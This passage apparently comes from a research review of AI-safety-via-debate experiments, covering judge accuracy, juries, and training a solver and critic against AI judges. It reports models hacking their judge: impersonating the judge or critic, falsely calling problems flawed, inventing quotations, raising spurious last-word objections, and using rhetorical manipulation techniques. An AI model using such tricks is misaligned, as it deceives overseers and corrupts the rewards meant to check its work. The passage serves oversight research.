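Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and some legal disputes. A good example is judging whether a drug works from a set of studies, two-thirds of which support it. They also argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on a long series of fuzzy judgements all being exactly right. This is sensible advice for a literature review, but some correct conclusions do depend on every part of the argument.

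A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the debaters to write such steps in the proof language Lean, so that a computer can check all of them, and keeping debate for the rest. Legal drafting is harder to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power through a few phrases in laws he drafted. A random check of the clauses would probably have missed them, and no computer can certify that a law contains no such phrase. Software involves both claims that many overlapping tests can support, such as that a program usually works, and claims that a single flaw refutes, such as that it is secure.

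Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people about each part of a computation as one way to make it robust. This protects against careless answers, but it doesn't make a delicate argument stable, because a proof with one false step is still wrong even if five people check every step. A stable argument needs separate lines of evidence for the conclusion itself.

Many practical questions mix the two. In the caffeine review, the overall result may hold even if a few studies are bad, but each study may be sound only if its data, design and analysis are all sound. If ten things must be right for a study to count, and each of those depends on ten more, Bob's chance of reaching a lie falls from one in four to one in 400, which is still high enough to be practical. But the review also depends on choices that affect every study, such as which outcome to measure, and a mistake there can make the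 overall result wrong even if all the studies are sound.

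## Whether debate makes judges more accurate

The proofs about debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Experimenters have tested the simpler question of whether judges answer correctly more often after reading a debate. In nearly all of these tests, the debaters were people or AI models following instructions, and none had been trained on a judge's verdicts.

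### Gains that came from a hidden text

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer a two-choice question about a story that was typically around 5,000 words long. The workers saw either the story alone, the story with short quotations that human writers had picked to support each answer, or the story with the quotations and a written argument for each side. They did best with the quotations and no arguments. One possible reason is that the writers worked separately and so didn't point out flaws in each other's arguments. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people still did about as well without any arguments.

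Debate started to help judges when Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from them in 2023. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of that study, debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. In 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported success with AI debaters too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported that its human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy.

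When the text is hidden from the judge, debate looks effective much more because the debaters quote from it than because they argue. The judge starts out close to guessing, and a debater who quotes the right sentence supplies the missing information. In Kenton and colleagues' version, software also confirmed that each quotation was genuine, so a dishonest debater could quote selectively but could not invent evidence. Two debaters searching a text for opposite purposes will probably find most of what matters in it. This is useful, but quotations helped Parrish's workers in the same way without a debate.

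Kenton and colleagues separated the two effects by hiding an article from the judge in only some of their tests. When the judge could not see the article, debate made it more accurate than answering alone, but not more accurate than a judge who had read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped slightly or not at all, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. Changing the number of turns or letting the judge reason step by step made little difference.

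Hiding the text from the judge is partly realistic. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far more transcripts than they could read, so they were effectively judges who could not see the text. But a judge can also see a whole program or proof and still be unable to tell whether it is right, and the early successes provide little evidence about that case.

### What the comparison condition hides

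Debate also looks better when compared with a consultant who is assigned a side and argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in Michael's human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate with 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about Covid and half with sceptical ones. They judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They could question the AI advisers, which had reference sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, but slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and under 5 points among sceptics, and the smaller difference could be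 due to chance.

The published breakdown makes it possible to ask what would happen with a more truthful consultant. Judges ended up right in 84 percent of the sessions where the consultant was defending the truth, and in 37 percent of those where it was defending a falsehood. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant who is right with probability x, their accuracy would be

0.37 + 0.47x

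This exceeds debate's 70.1 percent once x is above about 0.7. A model that could choose its own side and consult reference sources might well be right more often than that.

However, average accuracy doesn't show how well debate protects judges from a bad adviser. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and only 49 percent of those judges were still right at the end. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23 percent of consultancies but only 9 percent of debates. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with model judges when one debater could choose which answer to defend. Compared with open consultancy, the judge did a bit worse when the choice was right and a lot better when it was wrong. Assigning sides is therefore a reasonable test for developers who fear that a system will mislead them on questions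 they can't check, but a poor test of whether debate improves on the current practice of asking one good model and deciding whether to believe it.

Part of debate's benefit may also come from the judge hearing both sides. In double consultancy, two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Even with trained debaters, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports judge accuracy of 82.5 percent for debate and 82.2 percent for double consultancy on easier questions, and 65.7 and 62.0 percent on harder ones.

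Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with the more realistic alternative, a person consulting a model that is usually right. In one experiment, 192 participants were right 71 percent of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer. In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each saw the model's answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The freelancers scored 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it. Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73 percent.

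In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Two larger debate experiments from 2026 partly address this gap. One used open consultancy but with AI judges, and the other used human judges but with an assigned consultant.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw and no debater had to defend an answer it disagreed with. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, running on the same model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone. The problems were 976 programming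 tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids. A computer can check the answers to all of them.

The judges' score was macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the more common verdict. For the label "correct", let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Then

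F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The same calculation for the label "incorrect" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70 percent, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

Debate made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

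| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
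| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The size of the gain depends on how the instructions are worded. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat this as the safer estimate. In all three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without many more correct ones being rejected. Accepting wrong solutions is the right error to reduce if the verdict is used as a training reward.

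Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the two failures, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge had to check the critic's objection. When the gpt-oss judge heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in most of its correct verdicts. Once a critic had spoken, it largely stopped checking and just summarised what the critic had said.

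The number of problems each model could solve alone was a poor predictor of whether debate would help. Debate helped with the larger Qwen debater, which solved only 8.5 percentage points more than its judge, but made no difference with the smaller one, which solved 13 points more than its judge. Five pairings is a very small sample, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the data can't show whether one of them would be enough. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis.

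Most of the benefit came from a single critique. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its verdict matched the one it gave after a full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. This doesn't fit well with the theory, in which debate gets its power from long exchanges that narrow a dispute to one step. But these problems may not have needed an exchange, because one input on which a program fails proves it wrong and leaves the proposer with no good reply.

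Another reason for caution is that, in the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. Developers could have used the critic's verdict directly and scored almost as well. A separate judge is worth having only if the critic might mislead, and these critics had no particular incentive to do so.

### Judges who are too weak to follow

Debate did much worse in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed about an expert-level multiple-choice question and one of them was right. The judges were two small, dated models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. They answered 19.6 percent of the questions correctly alone and 49.2 percent after a debate. But the debate had narrowed the options to two, so choosing between them at random would have scored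 50 percent. Judges scored 57.0 percent when they read the two models' independent arguments instead.

Jiang and colleagues propose cooperation instead of debate. The two models look for the point that their disagreement depends on, and either may switch to the other's answer. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1 percent. But the models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer, so the judge had little left to decide. Always siding with the more accurate of the two models would have scored 64.6 percent. The method also depends on the models being honest, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and it removes the conflict of interest that is supposed to stop debaters from agreeing on a lie. With stronger judges, debate scored about 3 points higher than cooperation.

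### How people respond to a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. Participants chose between two general statements about a topic, then between two specific ones, and rated their confidence. On supersonic aircraft, for example, they first chose whether or not humans have managed to build reliable ones, then whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or supported research into them and then gave up. Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again.

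A debate can't correct readers who already know the answer, so Carro and colleagues wanted about half of each group to start with the true general belief. Most groups were close to an even split, and where one side was too large, a script removed some of its responses at random. In the main debate group, 47 people began with the true general belief and 45 with the false one.

Accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in this group. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the debates pushed people equally in both directions. After correction for the study's many tests, the p-value is 0.028, so the shift towards the truth is probably real.

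The test does not establish that the readers became good judges. The group was balanced on general beliefs but not on specific answers, and it began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. Two more groups, who read debates of the same kind before discussing them, improved from 52.0 to 63.0 percent and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. The final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, and ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the headline sixteen.

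Consultancy did not make judges more accurate. Accuracy among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant with an assigned side fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The main debate group's final accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than theirs, but samples this small would produce a gap of that size by chance roughly one time in four. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but in the group that tested this, accuracy after the debate was 58.4 percent, which was not significantly above chance.

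Juries were more accurate than individuals after a debate. Carro and colleagues formed the juries afterwards by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, a difference of only two groups in the final total. The gain after debate is significant under both methods, at the same level as the individual result, but the juries are made up largely of the same people, so they don't confirm that result independently. Voting did not help before the debate, as expected when members are right less than half the time. Discussion after the debate did not help either. In the groups that discussed the question among themselves, accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

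Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, possibly by chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The study's title makes this sound like a victory for people because it compares changes in accuracy, not accuracy itself. Before reading anything, GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the best human jury was after a debate, probably because the facts were in its training data.

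In other runs, Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold a false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. These runs are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so a judge that kept the false belief may only have been following instructions.

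Panels of model judges mostly failed to improve accuracy, and going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Discussion did help seven-judge panels that mixed different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models.

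### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from calling several different comparisons "debate".

| Study | Judges | What the judge lacked | Compared with | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | People | Time to read the story | Quotations alone | No gain |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden article | Models | The article | Judge alone | Gain |
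| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Models | Skill | Judge alone | Small or none |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Knowledge and sources | Assigned consultant | +10 points |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | Skill | Consultant with its own answer | Gain in 3 of 5 pairings |
| Jiang and colleagues | Small models | Skill | Two independent advisers | −8 points |
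| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge | Their own earlier answers | +16 points |

Debate helps most reliably when the judge lacks a fact but can recognise it once a debater presents it. This explains the gains when articles were hidden from the judge. It may also explain why people gained more than models in Carro and colleagues' study, since the models already knew most of the facts. When the judge lacks skill, the result depends on whether the objection is easier to check than the original answer. For example, even a mediocre judge can check an input that makes a program fail. But when two experts disagree about graduate-level chemistry, the objection is often no easier to check than the answer, and a small model judging them has little to go on except how convincing each side sounds.

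It seems a judge can be too strong or too weak to benefit from debate. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues saw small gains only when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Carro and colleagues think their AI judges may fit the same pattern: Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and the small open models too weak to evaluate their arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap in ability. Human judges don't fit the pattern neatly, since they gained from debate even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters.

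Elasky and colleagues suggest that, before relying on debate for a given task, developers measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Measuring whether the judge checks only requires reading its replies. Comparing the critic with the judge requires problems with known answers, so for work that nobody can check, developers would have to make the comparison on easier problems and hope that the result holds on the hard ones.

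## Training with a judge that can be misled

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the debaters had never learned from the judge's verdicts. Once they do, a judge that was accurate in a test can become unreliable without changing, because the debaters start to give kinds of answers that the test didn't contain.

Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, and a model solves 70 percent of its problems. The judge then accepts 68 percent of the model's answers. Now suppose a certain phrase makes the judge accept 99 percent of answers, right or wrong, and the model uses it once in 10,000 answers. A test on 1,000 answers has about a nine in ten chance of containing no example of the phrase. But the model will probably produce it during a long training run, and answers with the phrase get an average reward of 0.99, more than the 0.95 the model would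 get for solving every problem without it. Once every answer contains the phrase, the verdicts carry almost no information about which answers are right.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

This is judge hacking, and it depends on systematic errors, which a judge repeats whenever an answer has a particular feature. A model can't learn to exploit random errors because they average out over many verdicts.

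AI judges make systematic errors even before anyone trains a model against them. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70 percent of the judge's mistakes consisted of accepting a wrong solution. Stronger judges resist some tricks better, but a model in training needs to find only one that works. When Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, their measure of how far it swayed the judge was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

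Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that the judge's performance on the worst claims an adversary can reach is crucial, not just its average performance. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1 percent of small questions. If a debate ends on a random one, the verdict is wrong 1 percent of the time. But if a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 such questions, there is a 63 percent chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong.

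Even a perfect debate inherits the mistakes that most people share, so better rules for narrowing down a dispute don't solve them. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats three design choices as separate from the rules that let the judge skip steps: when to consult people, how to train the judges, and whether to allow counterarguments.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries as a partial defence, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. If each trick works on 30 percent of judges, independently, it has a 16 percent chance of fooling a majority of a five-member jury. But a model in training can try many tricks. If it tries 20, the chance that at least one fools the majority is 97 percent, or about 64 percent with 15 jurors. A jury makes the search for a successful trick harder, but it helps much more if developers also limit the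 length of the search or replace jurors during training.

Carro and colleagues' results with panels of AI judges give some support to the emphasis on diversity. When the judges were copies of one model, those who held the right answer against the majority gave it up during discussion more often than those who held a wrong answer corrected it (25.8 versus 17.7 percent in panels of three). In panels of seven that mixed models and personalities, the pattern reversed, with 11.1 percent giving up a right answer and 27.8 percent correcting a wrong one. But the debaters argued for assigned statements and could not adapt to the panel, so the experiment doesn't show how well a diverse panel would resist a model trained to persuade it.

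### Techniques that sway human readers

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges when an opponent is there to answer it. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit in a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect, both drawing on the same story. The researchers then rewrote either the honest or the dishonest side's speeches to use one of four techniques: anchoring (which exploits people's tendency to stick with what they hear first), logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, or length. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and two versions of every combination of technique and side, for a total of 68 debates.

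Each of 369 people read one debate, named the culprit, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right. On average, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win half the verdicts in a plain debate would win about 59 percent by using one.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but at most about 80 people judged each technique, too few to estimate effects of this size precisely. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of the apparent effect of length may have come from a better argument.

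Liu and colleagues also selected which debates to use. They showed each rewritten debate to six language models, kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6-point figure therefore probably overstates what a typical attempt at manipulation would achieve. But this selection is fairly mild compared with training, which also keeps whatever works, over a great many rounds and using the verdicts of the actual judge instead of a stand-in.

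These techniques helped whichever side used them, so the study doesn't show that manipulation makes verdicts less accurate overall. If both sides are equally skilled at manipulation, the effects might cancel out. That is less likely if one side always speaks last, as the critic does in most of the training experiments.

### Training a solver and its critic together

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to debate made judges significantly more accurate on reading-comprehension questions, which earlier work had failed to do. But the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the training could improve the arguments without making any model better at choosing the right answer.

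Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model produce its own answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In one role, as Alice, it solved a problem. In the other, as Bob, it read her solution and criticised it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If r is the share of votes for Alice, she earned r and Bob earned

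1 − r

so with six votes out of eight, Alice got 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both roles updated the same model, while the judge never changed. By itself, the judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems. The model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

In the comparison condition, Alice worked without a critic and the judge rewarded her directly. A further run used the true answers as the reward, to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.63 percent without a critic, 74.74 percent with one and 77.30 percent with true answers. The share of the possible improvement that debate recovered is

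(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

A gain of two points is small, and there were only three runs without a critic, four with one and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but admit that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Alice's accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself. Without a critic, her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, whereas with a critic her accuracy levelled off. Kenton and colleagues could find each peak only because they had the true answers. Developers who need an AI judge usually don't have them, so they can't tell when to stop training. If a method peaks at 73 percent and then declines, they may end up with a much worse model than the peak suggests.

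To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses the same counts as the F1 score, plus TN, the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.58. If Alice learns to be more convincing without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 74 correct solutions and 23 wrong ones. Her reward rises from 0.80 to 0.97, and the judge is still right 76 percent of the time, but its MCC drops to 0.17. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

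In the transcripts, Alice fooled the judge when the critic, Bob, was absent. She declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. The impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was there to object, Alice never began impersonating anyone, although she still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

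Some of the stability may reflect slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so Alice had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. Slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, but a comparison with equal amounts of training for Alice would be more convincing.

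Two other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, as people do in ordinary RLHF, Alice hacked it faster than when it read one solution at a time. Requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse hacking in the end.

### What the critic learned

Bob was hacking the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post with the same title as the paper, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The collapse makes sense under the rules, because Bob earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and he can tailor his attack to what Alice has already written. If he wins every time, Alice earns nothing for any solution,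 so her reward doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. Bob could still think privately at any length. Under the limit, he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. At 150 words he became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, though Alice's accuracy held up.

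The length limit also excludes objections that take longer to explain. Debate theory suggests this could matter little when a solution has one wrong step, since Bob only has to name it. But a missing assumption that affects an entire argument may take several paragraphs to explain, especially if the judge is weaker than Bob. Kenton and colleagues could count how often the judge erred but couldn't tell which subtle flaws it would have caught with a longer critique.

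Asking Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. When his instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training but rarely later, and he ended up behaving the same as a Bob told to attack. The incentives could also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but training brought her back to about the same peak accuracy as before, since correct answers were the easier way to win.

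Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest Bob. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's job is to put her under as much pressure as possible, like a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. This makes sense as long as the pressure is greater when she is wrong. They concede that their Bob fell short of this, making silly demands in capital letters that the judge recognise a "catastrophic" flaw.

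Bob could instead be rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, but this proved difficult even with the answers available. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob directly for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and he learned to do it. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge, he improved only slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. A critic may therefore be able to recognize the right answer and still do better by misleading the judge.

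Alice's accuracy fell when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. She used the reply partly to protest in capitals, but the judge was influenced more by the mathematics. In early tests with the stronger judge, letting her reply made no difference.

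### Why similar experiments came out differently

In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and critic with much the same aim, but on easier mathematics and with a much weaker judge. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used less compute. Instead of training a model, it had one write many solutions and critiques, then selected those that did best with the judge.

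| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programs, Lean proofs, ARC puzzles |
| How behaviour improved | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from samples |
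| Last speaker | Critic, or solver with a reply | Critic | Critic, or solver with a reply |

In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the solver's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, correct or not. When it had two turns, it would first agree that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also got worse, but more slowly.

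The solver kept improving because this kind of training compares each solution's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average. Learning fails only when the judge rejects almost everything, which is probably what happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit. Wells and colleagues' critic could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn, or nearly 600 words, so it had far more room for rhetoric than a critic limited to 150 words.

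The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Critics in both learned to exploit the judge, and Kenton and colleagues contained the problem with a stronger judge and shorter critiques. The results differ more in the runs without a critic, where accuracy kept rising for Wells and colleagues but eventually fell for Kenton and colleagues. One possible reason is that Wells and colleagues, who budgeted for about 100 training steps, stopped before accuracy could fall. Their results also come from a single random seed, and they admit they worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the comparison.

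They blame the spurious objections on the rules of the game, which give the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest. Possible fixes include penalising the critic when the solver exposes a false objection, or having both sides submit final statements at the same time. It isn't clear whether such fixes would end the problem or move it elsewhere. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, which has much more elaborate rewards, and they report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

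Arcadia found that a critic helped, but that making the critic better at winning added almost nothing. To select solutions, it used a best-of-n rule, which draws n samples and keeps the one the judge likes most. For a solution ranked k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance of selection is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 solutions and n set to 10, the solution the judge rates highest is selected 18 percent of the time, and one of its top five 65 percent. On programming problems, this selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the accuracy of the chosen programs. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss in accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on any of the three kinds of task.

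This appears to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in early tests that an untrained critic did no better than no critic. The most likely explanation is that selection only picks from what the model would already write, separately for each problem, so the solver never learns to use a trick, such as impersonating the judge, on every problem. Kenton and colleagues have evidence that such tricks spread easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. A fixed critic will eventually miss some tricks if the solver keeps inventing new ones. Arcadia acknowledges that its problems may have been too easy, and its selection too weak, for a better critic to matter. Its main analysis covered only 28 problems.

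In a second experiment that varied how hard the agents tried to win, the opposing debater seems to have protected the judge from exploitation without helping it solve harder problems. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returned to the 2018 idea of a judge who sees only selected pixels. When the judge was fixed, its accuracy fell in consultancy as the lone adviser got better at choosing pixels, but stayed flat in debate. Debate was barely more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over random pixels, and when the judges were also trained, it did about as well as consultancy. Kenton and colleagues' results look similar, since most of debate's benefit came from preventing a decline.

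### From mathematics to questions without an answer key

Mathematics is a favourable place to test this protection because a judge who doubts a critique can redo the calculation, and Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two-thirds of the problems. The judge would be much less able to check a critique if Alice were proposing a research plan or interpreting an ambiguous experiment. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but empty arguments to be substantially harder to detect on such questions, and the detective debates suggest that human judges would struggle too.

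The mathematical test may have been harder than real oversight in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. If Bob found a false step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was correct anyway. On a question where people need the reasoning itself, a single exposed flaw could be enough for the judge to decide against Alice.

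Developers would also lack true answers to check their training settings against. Kenton and colleagues found that balancing the game took some care and repeated adjustment, and they used the true answers to see whether their choices had worked. Someone training a model to write safety reports could watch for warning signs, such as a critic that always wins or a judge whose replies keep getting shorter, but neither would show how many bad reports the judge is accepting. Settings chosen on mathematics might transfer to safety reports, although the right length for a critique probably depends on how much explanation the report's flaws need.

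Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models with a small judge on questions without clear answers, then using a more powerful judge's verdicts as a substitute for ground truth. This would catch tricks that fool only the small judge but miss those that fool both, and there may be many of these because language models share many of their errors. Human experts could examine a sample of the cases where the small judge's approval rose most during training, where a shared weakness would be most likely to appear.

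## Markets and payments for truthful information

A model in training can exploit a weak judge because its reward depends on what the judge believes. A prediction market ties the reward to later events instead. An AI system that bets that an experiment will replicate loses money if the replication fails, however well it argued. Markets could therefore help with oversight wherever someone will eventually learn the answer. Some related designs are meant to work without the answer, by comparing each report with others.

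### How a price can reward honesty

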